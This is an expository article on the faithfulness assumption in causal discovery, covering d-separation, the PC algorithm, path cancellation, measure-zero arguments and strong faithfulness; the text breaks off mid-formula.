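# Faithfulness in causal discovery and in tests for modular structure

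## What faithfulness says and how it is used

Faithfulness is an assumption used in causal discovery, which tries to work out from data what causes what. Under this assumption, whenever two variables are statistically independent, either outright or after allowing for other variables, the causal structure behind the data lacks a corresponding connection. Suppose a drug and recovery are independent in some population. A researcher who assumes faithfulness can conclude that the drug does not affect recovery there. Without that assumption, the drug might still help by one route and harm by another, with the two effects happening to sum to zero.

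That other story sounds far-fetched, which is a good part of the assumption's appeal. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, made faithfulness one of three axioms that tie causal diagrams to probabilities, and many discovery algorithms still lean on it. A 2021 test of whether a learning algorithm is modular relies on an algorithmic version of the same idea. (In AI interpretability the word has other, unrelated meanings, such as the accuracy of a model's stated reasoning or of a circuit explanation.)

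### Causal graphs and d-separation

A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen, 2026) interprets an arrow from X to Y to mean that changing X from outside can shift the distribution of Y, even with everything else fixed. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting point, so the graph is usually called a directed acyclic graph (DAG). A DAG can still represent feedback if each variable has a time index. For example, income in one period can affect consumption in the next, so the arrows run forward in time and don't form a loop.

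A causal graph specifies a pattern of independences between variables, but not the numbers or equations that relate them. The same arrow can stand for a straight-line relation between two quantities or for a coin whose bias depends on something else. X and Y are independent if knowing one doesn't help in guessing the other, and they are conditionally independent given Z if knowing X doesn't help in guessing Y once Z is known. The whole pattern follows from three small arrangements of arrows.

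The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates a chain with a gas grill, where the gas level affects the flame and the flame affects how well the meat cooks. Across many barbecues, gas level and doneness are correlated. But someone who already knows the height of the flame learns nothing more about the meat by checking the gas.

In a fork, one cause has two effects. Spirtes and his co-authors discuss a television set with a balky switch. When the circuit closes, sound and picture both come on, so sound and picture go together, and once one knows the state of the circuit the sound is no further news about the picture. Knowing only that somebody pressed the switch is not good enough. The switch sometimes fails, so hearing the sound still raises the chance of a picture. (The example started life as an objection. Its inventor had left the circuit out of the diagram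 and drawn the switch as the direct cause of both effects, which made the leftover dependence look mysterious.)

Colliders, which are common effects of two variables, confuse people because conditioning on one can create dependence instead of removing it. In an example from *Causal Diagrams and Causal Models*, burglaries and earthquakes are independent, and either can set off a burglar alarm. Once the alarm has rung, news of a small earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake already explains the alarm. *D-separation for applied researchers* (2025) gives an example with two fair coins, where the collider is the number of heads. The tosses are independent, but among those with exactly one head, a head on the first coin guarantees a tail on the second. Conditioning on an effect of the collider, such as a neighbour's phone call about the alarm, also makes the causes dependent,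 but more weakly.

D-separation is the rule that puts these arrangements together in a graph of any size. A path, for this purpose, is any route along the arrows from one variable to another, with or against their direction. A set of variables Z blocks a path in either of two cases:

- the path runs through a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z;
- the path runs through a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants (the variables it affects, directly or indirectly) is in Z.

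Z d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them. When Z is empty, chains and forks leave a path open, and colliders block it.

### The Markov condition and its converse

So far this is a rule about drawings. Two assumptions connect the drawing to the data, and they run in opposite directions:

- The causal Markov condition: if Z d-separates X and Y in the causal graph, then X and Y are conditionally independent given Z in the distribution.
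- Faithfulness: if X and Y are conditionally independent given Z in the distribution, then Z d-separates X and Y in the causal graph.

Usage varies a little. Spirtes and his co-authors call a distribution and a graph "faithful to one another" when both statements hold, but their Faithfulness Condition is only the converse.

The Markov condition is easier to justify than faithfulness. Pearl and Verma proved in 1991 that it holds whenever each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own noise term, and the noise terms are independent of each other, whatever the functions are. The condition can still fail in practice, most obviously when the diagram leaves out a common cause, as the one in the television example left out the circuit. But the theorem's conditions make it clear when to expect it to hold. There is no such theorem for faithfulness, because faithfulness depends on the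 particular numbers in the functions, and some choices of numbers violate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats faithfulness as a methodological principle and not as part of what causation means.

Why not make do with the Markov condition, then? Because it only ever yields independences, and so it can never count against an arrow. The algebra makes this vivid. Any joint distribution of three variables satisfies

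P(X, Y, Z) = P(X) · P(Y | X) · P(Z | X, Y).

The Markov condition lets one write the joint distribution as a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on that variable's direct causes. For the graph in which X points to Y and Z, and Y points to Z, the product is P(X) P(Y | X) P(Z | X, Y). Any distribution over three variables can be written this way by applying the definition of conditional probability twice. This fully connected graph therefore fits any data, even data from three independent coin tosses. There are six such graphs for three variables, one for each ordering, and all of them fit. With the Markov condition alone, no amount of data would give a researcher grounds to remove an arrow.

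Minimality, the remaining axiom in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, is weaker than faithfulness. It rules out any graph from which one could erase arrows and still satisfy the Markov condition, so it removes all the arrows in the coin example. But it can't always single out one graph. Suppose X and Z are independent but become dependent given Y, and every other pair is dependent throughout. The collider X → Y ← Z fits these data, and so does the full triangle in which X affects Z both directly and through Y and the two effects cancel. The triangle is also minimal, since erasing any of its arrows would imply an independence that the data do not show. Only faithfulness favours the collider. The encyclopedia defends faithfulness here on the grounds that a structure that implies the observed independence is preferable to one that merely permits it. That preference seems reasonable, but it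 leads to the wrong graph if the effects do in fact cancel.

### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who introduced it in 1991, is the standard example of causal discovery by independence tests. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) lists its assumptions. PC assumes the Markov condition, faithfulness, causal sufficiency (no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two measured ones) and correct results from the statistical tests. Correct results are a lot to expect from real data, but assuming them makes it easier to see what faithfulness contributes.

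*Causation, Prediction, and Search* traces the algorithm on a five-variable graph in which A causes B, B causes C and D, and C and D both cause E. The algorithm receives only the answers to questions of the form "are these two variables independent given those?", not the graph itself.

PC starts with an undirected edge between every pair of variables, which makes ten edges in this example. It then tests each pair for independence, first with no conditioning, then conditioning on one other variable, then on two, and so on. When some set makes a pair independent, PC deletes the edge between them and records the set, called the separating set. In the example, no pair is independent without conditioning. Conditioning on B makes four pairs independent (A and C, A and D, A and E, C and D), and conditioning on C and D together makes B and E independent. PC deletes those five edges, and the five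 that remain are the correct ones.

PC tests small conditioning sets first because large ones are impractical. With 37 variables of three values each, testing one pair given all the rest means comparing frequencies across 3^35 possible states, about fifty quadrillion, nearly all of which would be empty in any real sample. Starting small avoids most such tests. PC also draws its conditioning sets only from variables still joined to one of the pair, so the sets never get large in a sparse graph. Spirtes and colleagues reported that PC could recover sparse graphs with up to a hundred variables.

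*Causal Discovery* (Magliacane, 2026) identifies edge removal as the step where PC first uses faithfulness. When a test shows that X and Y are independent in the data given some set S, faithfulness implies that S d-separates them in the graph. No set can d-separate two variables joined by an arrow, so PC removes the edge. Without faithfulness, PC may delete an edge that exists. The Markov condition prevents the opposite mistake, which is keeping an edge that does not exist. If no arrow joins X and Y, some set d-separates them, and the Markov condition implies that they are independent given that set. PC eventually tests such a set and deletes the edge.

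PC then looks for colliders. It checks every unshielded triple X – Z – Y, meaning one in which X and Y each have an edge to Z but not to each other. If the separating set for X and Y does not contain Z, PC draws arrows into Z from both sides. In the example, C and D each have an edge to E but not to each other, and their separating set contains only B, so PC draws C → E ← D. Because that set contains B, PC does not draw a collider at B in the triple C – B – D.

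This step also uses faithfulness, though less obviously. Suppose X and Y are independent given S, and Z is not in S. If the arrows at Z formed a chain or a fork, the path through Z would be open, and by faithfulness X and Y would be dependent given S. Since they are independent, both arrows must point into Z, which makes Z a collider. If Z is in S, it cannot be a collider, because conditioning on a collider would open the path and, by faithfulness, make X and Y dependent.

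Faithfulness can hold for the edges of a graph but fail for its colliders. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012) calls these two parts adjacency-faithfulness and orientation-faithfulness, and shows that PC can go wrong even with unlimited data if only the first holds. For example, in a chain A → B → C, A and C may happen to be independent both unconditionally and given B. PC then correctly deletes the edge between A and C in its first round, with an empty separating set. Because B is not in that set, PC wrongly makes B a collider.

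Finally, PC orients whatever other edges it can, mainly by two rules. If there is an arrow A → B, a plain edge B – C, and no edge between A and C, the plain edge must become B → C, since the other direction would make B a collider, which the previous step would have found. If a directed route already leads from A to B, a plain edge between them must become A → B, since the other direction would close a loop. Current versions apply four rules, due to Christopher Meek. These rules orient nothing in the five-variable example, but the first one applies to the burglar alarm example if we add the neighbour's phone call. Once PC has found burglar → alarm ← earthquake, the remaining edge must be alarm → call.

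These last rules don't rely on faithfulness again, but they do propagate any errors from the collider step. *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (2025) describes a long chain of variables in which a single false collider near one end makes PC orient every arrow further along the chain backwards.

In the five-variable example, three edges (A – B, B – C and B – D) never get a direction, because independences alone cannot determine it. The chain X → Z → Y, its reversal X ← Z ← Y and the fork X ← Z → Y all imply exactly one independence, that of X and Y given Z, so independences cannot distinguish them. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. Verma and Pearl proved in 1990 that two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they have the same edges, ignoring direction, and the same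 unshielded colliders. PC's first two steps find these edges and colliders, and the last step directs the other edges whose direction follows from them. The output is a partly directed graph that represents the class. An edge has an arrowhead if it has the same direction in every member, and is plain otherwise. In the example the class has four members, because the three plain edges can be directed in any way that puts at most one arrowhead at B.

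Spirtes and his co-authors proved that if all the assumptions hold, PC returns the class that contains the true graph. Narrowing the class further requires either an assumption about the form of the equations or experiments.

### A cancellation, with numbers

Take three variables. X1 is pure noise, and the other two follow these equations:

X2 = 0.5·X1 + noise

X3 = −0.4·X1 + 0.8·X2 + noise

*Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) opens with a family of models whose true graph is a full triangle: X1 → X2, X2 → X3 and X1 → X3. The noise terms are independent of each other and normally distributed with variance 1, and the three coefficients are free.

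There is a medical story with the same shape, which Hesslow told in 1976 and which *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) repeats. Birth-control pills can raise the risk of thrombosis directly. They also prevent pregnancy, and pregnancy is itself a cause of thrombosis. If the two effects happen to balance, women on the pill get thrombosis exactly as often as women who are not. (Read X1 as going without the pill, X2 as pregnancy and X3 as thrombosis, and even the signs match, though real risks are not linear equations.)

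In the numerical version the direct arrow from X1 to X3 contributes −0.4, and the route through X2 contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The total is zero. Substituting the equation for X2 into the equation for X3 shows how complete the cancellation is: X3 comes out as 0.8 times the noise in X2, plus its own noise, and X1 has dropped out. This is path cancellation. The triangle has no d-separations at all, so faithfulness requires every pair to be dependent under every form of conditioning. There are six cases to check:

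| Pair | Conditioning on | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | nothing | 0.45 |
| X1 and X3 | nothing | 0 |
| X2 and X3 | nothing | 0.56 |
| X1 and X2 | X3 | 0.54 |
| X1 and X3 | X2 | −0.34 |
| X2 and X3 | X1 | 0.62 |

Five of the six are comfortably far from zero. The sixth is enough to sink the analysis.

PC starts with undirected edges between all three variables. In the first round, with no conditioning, X1 and X3 are independent, so PC deletes the edge between them and records an empty separating set. That edge belongs in the graph, because raising X1 by one unit with X2 fixed lowers X3 by 0.4. The other two edges survive the next round, leaving the unshielded triple X1 – X2 – X3. Since X2 is not in the separating set, PC treats it as a collider and returns X1 → X2 ← X3. PC has therefore lost the edge between X1 and X3 and reversed X2 → X3, and only X1 → X2 is right. These errors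 occurred even though every test result was correct, the Markov condition held, and there were no hidden common causes, because faithfulness failed.

If the direct effect had been −0.3, the covariance of X1 and X3 would have been 0.1, and PC with perfect tests would have kept all three edges and oriented none of them. That output is true but not very informative, because it allows any of the six fully connected graphs. With the exact cancellation, PC returns a single graph with every edge oriented, and nothing in that output indicates that an assumption was violated.

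Some violations can be detected. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) gives a four-variable example in which X affects Y directly with strength 2 and through the chain X → Z → W → Y with strength −2. The two effects cancel, so PC again finds X and Y independent and deletes a real edge. But its other tests lead it to output the undirected chain X – Z – W – Y, in which X and Y should be dependent. A simple consistency check will show that this contradicts the test that found them independent. Exclusive-or relations, feedback control and deterministic relations can also violate faithfulness by producing independences that no d-separation accounts for.

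In the triangle there is no contradiction to find. PC never gets round to testing X1 and X3 given X2, but running that test would not help: the two are dependent given X2, which is just what the collider implies. Zhang and Spirtes showed in 2008 that a cancellation of this kind is undetectable from the independences. With normally distributed noise it is worse than that. Let X1 and X3 be independent, with variances 1 and 1.64, and set

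X2 = 0.5·X1 + 0.49·X3 + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.61. Up to rounding, this collider model generates the same joint distribution as the original triangle. It has the same variances and the same correlations, and a normal distribution has nothing else to compare, so a larger sample cannot tell the two models apart.

The true model and the model PC returns imply different effects of interventions. Raising X2 by one unit raises X3 by 0.8 in the true model but has no effect on X3 in PC's model. An analyst who trusted PC's graph and wanted to increase X2 would raise X3, expecting X2 to rise by 0.49 units for each unit of X3, but X2 would not change.

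## The case for faithfulness as a default

The effects in the triangle cancelled only because the direct effect was exactly −0.4. Defenders of faithfulness accept that effects can cancel, but they think such an exact balance takes a coincidence, and that a researcher who finds an independence should prefer an explanation that doesn't need one.

### The measure-zero argument

Call the effect of X1 on X2 a, the effect of X2 on X3 b, and the direct effect of X1 on X3 c, and keep every noise variance at 1. Each of the six independences that could turn up in the triangle then amounts to an equation:

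| Independence | Holds exactly when |
|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | a = 0 |
| X1 and X3 | c + ab = 0 |
| X2 and X3 | b + a²b + ac = 0 |
| X1 and X2, given X3 | a − bc = 0 |
| X1 and X3, given X2 | c = 0 |
| X2 and X3, given X1 | b = 0 |

Three of these equations remove an arrow. The other three describe cancellations, including the one in the example. Each equation defines a surface in the three-dimensional space of coefficients, and the six surfaces together have zero volume. Someone who drew a, b and c at random from three bell curves would therefore get an unfaithful triangle with probability zero.

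The argument carries over to bigger graphs because the equations are always polynomials. In a linear model with normal noise, the parameters are the coefficients and noise variances, and a partial correlation is zero exactly when some polynomial in them is zero. In a discrete model the parameters are the entries of the conditional probability tables. The probability of any full combination of values is a product of such entries, and the probability of a partial combination is a sum of such products. X and Y are independent given Z when

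P(x, y, z) · P(z) = P(x, z) · P(y, z)

for all values x, y and z, so this too is a set of polynomial equations.

A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has finitely many roots if it has one variable. If it has several, fixing all but one of them gives a line, and almost every such line contains finitely many roots. Finitely many points have no length, so adding up the lengths over all the lines shows that the set of roots has no volume.

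The remaining step is to show that the polynomial isn't zero everywhere, except when d-separation implies the independence, in which case it is. For every other independence, it's enough to show that X and Y are dependent for at least one setting of the parameters. *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 2013), which first appeared in 1995, did this for discrete variables. The original proof relied on a property that distributions over binary variables don't always have, and Meek repaired it in 1998. Since a graph has only finitely many possible independences, it follows that the unfaithful parameter settings for any DAG over discrete variables have zero volume. Meek credits the linear Gaussian version of this theorem to Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines.

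Critics had been asking how anyone could be confident that a population is faithful to its causal graph. Meek's theorem shows that every graph has a faithful discrete distribution with a given number of values per variable, and even that had been unclear before. Meek was more cautious about what the theorem meant for learning from data, where he suspected that near-violations of faithfulness were the real problem.

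### Beyond linear and discrete models

Real mechanisms need not be linear or discrete. The claim that faithfulness is typical for other mechanisms too was folklore until Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2026), in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?*, proved a version with no restrictions on the mechanisms. A Bayesian network is a DAG together with a mechanism for each variable. The space of all such networks generally has infinitely many dimensions and no natural notion of volume, so they instead used total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event.

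Measured this way, the faithful distributions for a given DAG form an open and dense set among all those that satisfy the Markov condition. Open means that a small enough change leaves a faithful distribution faithful, and dense means that every unfaithful distribution has faithful ones arbitrarily close to it. The unfaithful distributions are therefore nowhere dense, which means that every region, however small, contains a smaller region with none of them in it.

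Openness follows from Steffen Lauritzen's 2024 result that independence is preserved under limits in total variation. To prove density, Boeken and colleagues start from an unfaithful network and mix in a little of another network that has the dependence the first one lacks. They have to mix each mechanism separately. If a single coin toss decided which network to run, the coin would act as a hidden common cause of all the variables, and the mixture might violate the Markov condition.

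Mixing can also destroy a dependence. Suppose X and Y both lie between −1 and 1. In one network they always have the same sign, and in the other they always have opposite signs, with the points otherwise spread evenly. X and Y are dependent in both networks, but a half-and-half mixture covers the whole square evenly and makes them independent. The proof still works because the quantity that must be zero for independence is again a polynomial in the mixing weight. It vanishes at only finitely many weights, so the dependence is present whenever the weight is small enough but not zero.

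Boeken and colleagues warn that this result doesn't automatically hold for the restricted classes of models that statisticians use. They show that for a broad family of parametric models, including the linear Gaussian and discrete ones, the faithful settings are open and dense and the unfaithful ones have zero volume, under regularity conditions and provided the class contains at least one faithful setting. That last condition can fail. For example, the triangles with c = −ab form a class with two free coefficients, and none of them is faithful.

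They also point out that a set can be small in one sense and large in the other. For example, suppose we remove an interval of length 1/4 from the middle of the interval from 0 to 1, then an interval of length 1/16 from the middle of each remaining piece, and so on, dividing the length by four at each step. The remaining set is nowhere dense, yet its total length is 1/2. So the theorem for unrestricted networks doesn't imply that a randomly drawn network is faithful with probability one. Such a claim would require choosing a probability measure over networks, and there is no standard one.

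### Stability and Occam's razor

Judea Pearl calls faithfulness "stability". An independence is stable if it survives every change to the parameters that leaves the graph the same. In the collider X1 → X2 ← X3, X1 and X3 are independent whatever the coefficients are. In the triangle, raising a from 0.5 to 0.6 removes the independence, since −0.4 + 0.48 = 0.08 rather than 0. In *Causality*, Pearl illustrates the idea with a picture of a chair. The picture might show one chair, or two chairs with one exactly hidden behind the other. Hardly anyone would take the second possibility seriously, because even a slight change of viewpoint would reveal the hidden chair.

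The stability argument concerns what happens when a system's parameters change, whereas the measure-zero argument concerns how the system got them. Researchers can also look for stability in data. If X1 and X3 are independent in several hospitals, or year after year, an accidental cancellation becomes hard to believe, because a, b and c would have had to change together in a way that preserved it.

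A third defence is that faithfulness is a form of Occam's razor. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses similar reasoning to prefer the collider to the triangle. In *How to Tackle an Extremely Hard Learning Problem*, Lin and Zhang (2018) say that a graph explains the independences its d-separations imply, and that faithfulness requires the true graph to explain every independence in the distribution.

Pearl's minimality condition is weaker than faithfulness. It requires only that no rival graph explain every independence the true graph explains and at least one more. It is stronger than the minimality axiom in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. The cancelling triangle satisfies that axiom but violates Pearl's condition, because the collider explains an independence that the triangle does not.

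### What the assumption buys

Assuming full faithfulness can be useful even if Pearl's condition already rules out the cancelling triangle. Zhang and Spirtes (2015), in *The three faces of faithfulness*, distinguish three roles for the assumption. It narrows down the graphs that could have produced a distribution, makes the search faster, and lets the search work with smaller samples.

Faithfulness is stronger than the first job requires. Whenever some graph is faithful to the distribution, Pearl's minimality leaves the same candidates as faithfulness does. To prove this, let H be a graph that is faithful to the distribution, and let G be any graph that satisfies the Markov condition and Pearl's minimality. Every independence that G implies holds in the distribution, and H implies every independence in the distribution, so H implies every independence that G does. If H implied any others,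 G would not be minimal. G and H therefore imply the same independences, so G is faithful too.

The weaker assumptions do better than faithfulness when no graph is faithful to the distribution. Suppose V1 affects V4 by two routes, one through V2 and one through V3, and V4 affects V5. If the two routes cancel, no DAG over the five variables is faithful to the resulting distribution, so a researcher who assumes faithfulness must reject every graph. Adjacency-faithfulness, which only requires that variables joined by an arrow are never independent, still yields the same three graphs that the researcher would have found without the cancellation.

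The extra strength of faithfulness is useful for the other two tasks. The SGS algorithm, a slower relative of PC, tests each pair of variables for independence given every subset of the rest, which can require about fifty million tests for 20 variables. PC's workload grows only roughly as p to the power q, where p is the number of variables and q is the largest number of neighbours of any variable.

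PC also needs less data because it conditions on small sets of variables. Zhang and Spirtes estimate that with discrete variables and a few thousand observations, tests that condition on more than four or five variables are typically not feasible. In genetics, where a study may have thousands of variables and only dozens of samples, researchers can use PC but not SGS.

They say they are not offering this gain in speed as a justification for assuming faithfulness. That seems right, because a fast algorithm gives a researcher a reason to hope that faithfulness holds, but no evidence that it does.

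### Convergence to the truth

A better justification would show, without assuming faithfulness, that acting on it helps researchers find the true graph. Lin (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Theory Choice*, uses an example built on the same two graphs to explain why that is difficult.

X, Y and Z each take the value 0 or 1. The researcher knows that the true graph is either the full triangle, in which X and Y both affect Z, or the collider X → Y ← Z. Other facts about the system are known, and what remains unknown is three probabilities: p1, p2 and p3 are the chances that Z = 1 when (X, Y) is (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The triangle allows any values, which fill a cube. The collider requires X and Z to be independent, which works out as

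p3 = p1/4 + p2.

This is a flat slice through the cube. Triangles on the slice are unfaithful, and for each one there is a collider model with the same joint distribution.

The point (1/2, 3/4, 7/8) lies on the slice. With these numbers, the triangle and the collider generate the same observational data at any sample size, but forcing Y to be 0 raises the chance that Z = 0 from 30% to 62.5% in the triangle and leaves it at 30% in the collider. Any method that uses only observational data must therefore be unreliable in at least one of these cases.

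The usual practice is to give up on all the triangles on the slice. A researcher could instead make an exception at the single point (1/2, 3/4, 7/8), betting on the triangle there and giving up on the collider. This alternative also gives up only a set of zero volume and makes it possible to learn the truth in every remaining case, so the measure-zero argument gives no reason to prefer the usual practice, even though the exception seems silly. This is a serious gap in the argument, regardless of whether cancellations are common.

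Lin and Zhang (2018), in *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption*, fill it by asking what is the best that any method can achieve. A method converges to the truth in a given case if its chance of naming the right equivalence class approaches 1 as the sample grows. Convergence in every case is impossible, so they ask for three lesser things:

- Convergence almost everywhere: for each equivalence class, the cases where the method fails are nowhere dense.
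- Local uniformity: wherever the method converges, one sample size is enough to make errors rare in all sufficiently similar cases with the same causal structure.
- A maximal domain: no other method converges in all the same cases and some further ones.

Some methods achieve all three. Every such method converges in every faithful case and fails in every unfaithful case that has the same distribution as a faithful one. The theorem covers any finite set of categorical variables and assumes only the Markov condition and independent samples from a fixed distribution.

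In the three-variable example, the first two requirements alone imply the result. Suppose a method converges to the triangle at some point on the slice. By local uniformity, it also converges to the triangle throughout a small ball around that point. The ball intersects the slice in a disc, and every point on the disc has a collider twin with the same data, so the method is wrong about the collider over the whole disc. A disc is not negligible in a flat slice, which rules out convergence almost everywhere.

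The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, because a method that favours the collider everywhere on the slice is wrong about the triangle only there, and the slice is a negligible part of the cube. This asymmetry favours the simpler graph here, and it is a better defence of Occam's razor than an appeal to taste. It also rules out the approach of the researcher with the single exception, who is right about one triangle and wrong about all its neighbours on the slice.

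The theorem supports proceeding as if faithfulness held, but not believing that it does. If the true graph is a triangle whose parameters lie on the slice, a method that meets Lin and Zhang's standard will converge to the wrong answer.

The argument also supports slightly less than full faithfulness. In their earlier version, Lin and Zhang show that a method that meets the standard must fail wherever the true graph violates Pearl's minimality. Where the true graph satisfies it but other, non-equivalent graphs do too, the method may or may not converge. To get to faithfulness, they add the assumption that *some* graph, not necessarily the true one, is faithful to the distribution, which researchers can test with observational data. So this argument and the one in *The three faces of faithfulness* lead to much the same conclusion, that Pearl's minimality is the part of faithfulness that needs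 a defence.

### What "almost all" takes for granted

The arguments about volume and density all concern the size of the set of exceptions, which is not the same as its probability. Meek connected the two by explicitly assuming that the parameters come from a smooth distribution, meaning one that gives no probability to any set of zero volume. Under that assumption, an unfaithful network has probability zero. The assumption fails if someone draws a and b at random and then sets c to −ab, which makes the triangle unfaithful every time.

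A further difficulty is that a missing arrow also corresponds to an equation, c = 0, whose solutions have no more volume than those of c = −ab. The theorem of Boeken and colleagues implies that among all distributions over a given set of variables, those with any independence are nowhere dense. A researcher who spread their beliefs smoothly over all possible triangles would never expect to find an independence, so they would have little use for PC.

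The argument requires a prior that gives the sparser graphs some probability of their own and spreads belief smoothly only within each graph. This is reasonable, since many things don't affect each other. An exact independence between X1 and X3 is then overwhelming evidence for the collider, because that independence has probability zero under the triangle.

But one could make the same allowance for cancellations. Suppose a researcher thinks that in one system out of fifty, something keeps c equal to −ab. An exact independence then no longer rules out the triangle, and in the linear Gaussian case a larger sample doesn't help. Lin and Zhang's standard is open to a similar objection, because being right about all the neighbouring cases matters less to someone who has reason to think they never occur in the system.

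The strength of the default depends on what a researcher knows about where the parameters come from. In Hesslow's example, there is no obvious reason why the direct effect of the pill on thrombosis should match its effect through pregnancy, so a researcher can reasonably treat an exact balance as too much of a coincidence. The default is harder to defend in an example from Boeken and colleagues. Opening a window lets in cold air, but a thermostat installed to keep the room at the same temperature turns up the heating, so the two effects cancel by design.

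## The case that finite data defeat it

Effects that nearly cancel leave a distribution faithful, so the measure-zero argument does not rule them out. In a finite sample they can be as harmful as an exact cancellation, which is why Meek suspected that near-violations were the real problem.

In the earlier triangle, with a = 0.5 and b = 0.8, changing the direct effect c from −0.4 to −0.3 makes the distribution faithful, and the correlation between X1 and X3 becomes 0.078. With 200 observations, an ordinary test at the 5% level misses a correlation that small about four times in five. When the test misses it, PC returns the same wrong collider as before and fails to find the effect of X2 on X3.

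In this case, increasing the sample to about 1,300 observations would give the test an 80% chance of finding the correlation. For the same chance, it would need about 129,000 observations if c is −0.39, and about 13 million if c is −0.399. The effect of X2 on X3 is 0.8 in all of these cases, so the mistake stays just as large while avoiding it takes far more data.

### Pointwise and uniform consistency

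A method is pointwise consistent if, for each distribution, its chance of error goes to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if its worst chance of error over all the distributions goes to zero. If a method is only pointwise consistent, the sample size a researcher needs can depend on the true distribution, which the researcher doesn't know. A researcher can choose a sufficient sample size in advance only if the method is uniformly consistent.

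Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, apply this distinction to tests of whether a causal effect θ equals some value θ₀. A test may accept, reject or return "no conclusion", and only wrong answers count as errors. Write Pⁿ for probability when the data are n independent draws from P, and "sup" for the worst case. Uniform consistency then requires that, as n grows,

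- sup Pⁿ(reject) → 0, over all faithful P with θ = θ₀;
- for every δ > 0, sup Pⁿ(accept) → 0, over all faithful P with |θ − θ₀| ≥ δ.

The δ is there because nobody expects a finite sample to distinguish an effect of zero from an effect of one millionth. Pointwise consistency has the same two conditions without the "sup".

Scheines and Spirtes, who had helped introduce the faithfulness axiom, proved with two co-authors that faithfulness and the Markov condition are not enough for uniform consistency if there may be hidden common causes or if the order of the variables is unknown. The only uniformly consistent tests in these cases are ones that never settle on an answer for any distribution.

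In one of their examples, which has no hidden variables, X1 and X2 both cause X3, and X3 causes X4. Under faithfulness, the independences in this system fit no other graph, so a researcher who knew them exactly could conclude that X3 affects X4. In a rival graph, the arrow between X3 and X4 is reversed, and X1 and X2 also affect X4 directly. X3 has no effect on X4 in this graph, yet the graph can produce a faithful distribution arbitrarily close to the first system's.

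For any sample size, some choice of the rival's parameters makes the two systems' distributions over whole samples differ by less than 1% in total variation. A test that correctly reports an effect 95% of the time in the first system will then report one at least 94% of the time in the second, where there is no effect. A larger sample only requires the rival to match the first system more closely.

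This argument applies to any kind of test, including independence tests, Bayesian tests and model-selection scores. It also rules out confidence intervals that both maintain their stated coverage and eventually exclude false values. It applies to Lin and Zhang's locally uniform methods too, because the sample size they need grows without limit as the cases approach a cancellation.

Robins and colleagues give a Bayesian reply to their own worst-case argument. As the sample grows, the distributions that produce the worst case must lie closer and closer to unfaithful ones, so a researcher with a fixed, smooth prior gives them less and less probability, and the posterior converges. But a real study has one sample of one size, and they cite a result by Robins and Wasserman that the posterior odds remain inconclusive if the prior probability of no confounding is small relative to the sample size.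 Whether faithfulness is useful in practice therefore depends on how common near-violations are at the sample sizes researchers have.

### Strong faithfulness

To count near-violations, one needs a threshold. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, which first appeared in 2003, supply one for linear models with normal noise. A distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a graph if, for every pair X and Y and every set S of other variables,

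S does not d-separate X and Y ⇔ |ρ(X, Y | S)| > λ.

Here ρ is the partial correlation, and λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary faithfulness and the Markov condition.

Any positive λ makes it possible to recover the Markov equivalence class with uniform consistency. Every partial correlation is either exactly zero or larger than λ in absolute value, so no test has to distinguish zero from values arbitrarily close to it. There are finitely many partial correlations, and each has a uniformly consistent test, so one sample size can make all the tests reliable together. The result holds for PC without modification and for related algorithms that allow hidden common causes. The required sample size grows roughly as 1/λ², so dividing λ by ten requires about a hundred times as much data.

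The assumption rules out weak arrows as well as near-cancellations, which is a lot to ask of a real system. It can't hold at all if λ is too large. For example, if three independent variables cause D, their squared correlations with D add up to at most 1, so they can't all exceed 0.58. Zhang and Spirtes also considered a milder rule, under which a small partial correlation implies only that the direct effect is small. It permits weak arrows, but algorithms then have to return "no conclusion" more often. (A later relative of this rule is the k-triangle-faithfulness of Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*.)

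Defenders of strong faithfulness use a version of the measure-zero argument. For a given graph, a smooth prior and any tolerance, say 1%, a small enough λ makes the prior probability of violations fall below the tolerance. This is true, but it doesn't establish how small λ has to be, and λ determines how much data a researcher needs.

### From surfaces to bands

Uhler and colleagues set out to measure how restrictive the assumption is. The table gives the six polynomials for the triangle, up to sign and positive factors, with their degrees and the correlations when a = 0.5, b = 0.8 and c = −0.3.

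| Pair | Conditioning on | Polynomial | Degree | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 and X2 | nothing | a | 1 | 0.45 |
| X1 and X3 | nothing | c + ab | 2 | 0.08 |
| X2 and X3 | nothing | b + a²b + ac | 3 | 0.59 |
| X1 and X2 | X3 | a − bc | 2 | 0.50 |
| X1 and X3 | X2 | c | 1 | −0.26 |
| X2 and X3 | X1 | b | 1 | 0.62 |

The smallest correlation is 0.078, so this distribution is strong-faithful for λ = 0.07 but not for λ = 0.1.

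Ordinary faithfulness excludes only the surfaces where a polynomial is zero. Strong faithfulness excludes every point where

|cov(X, Y | S)| ≤ λ · √(var(X | S) · var(Y | S)),

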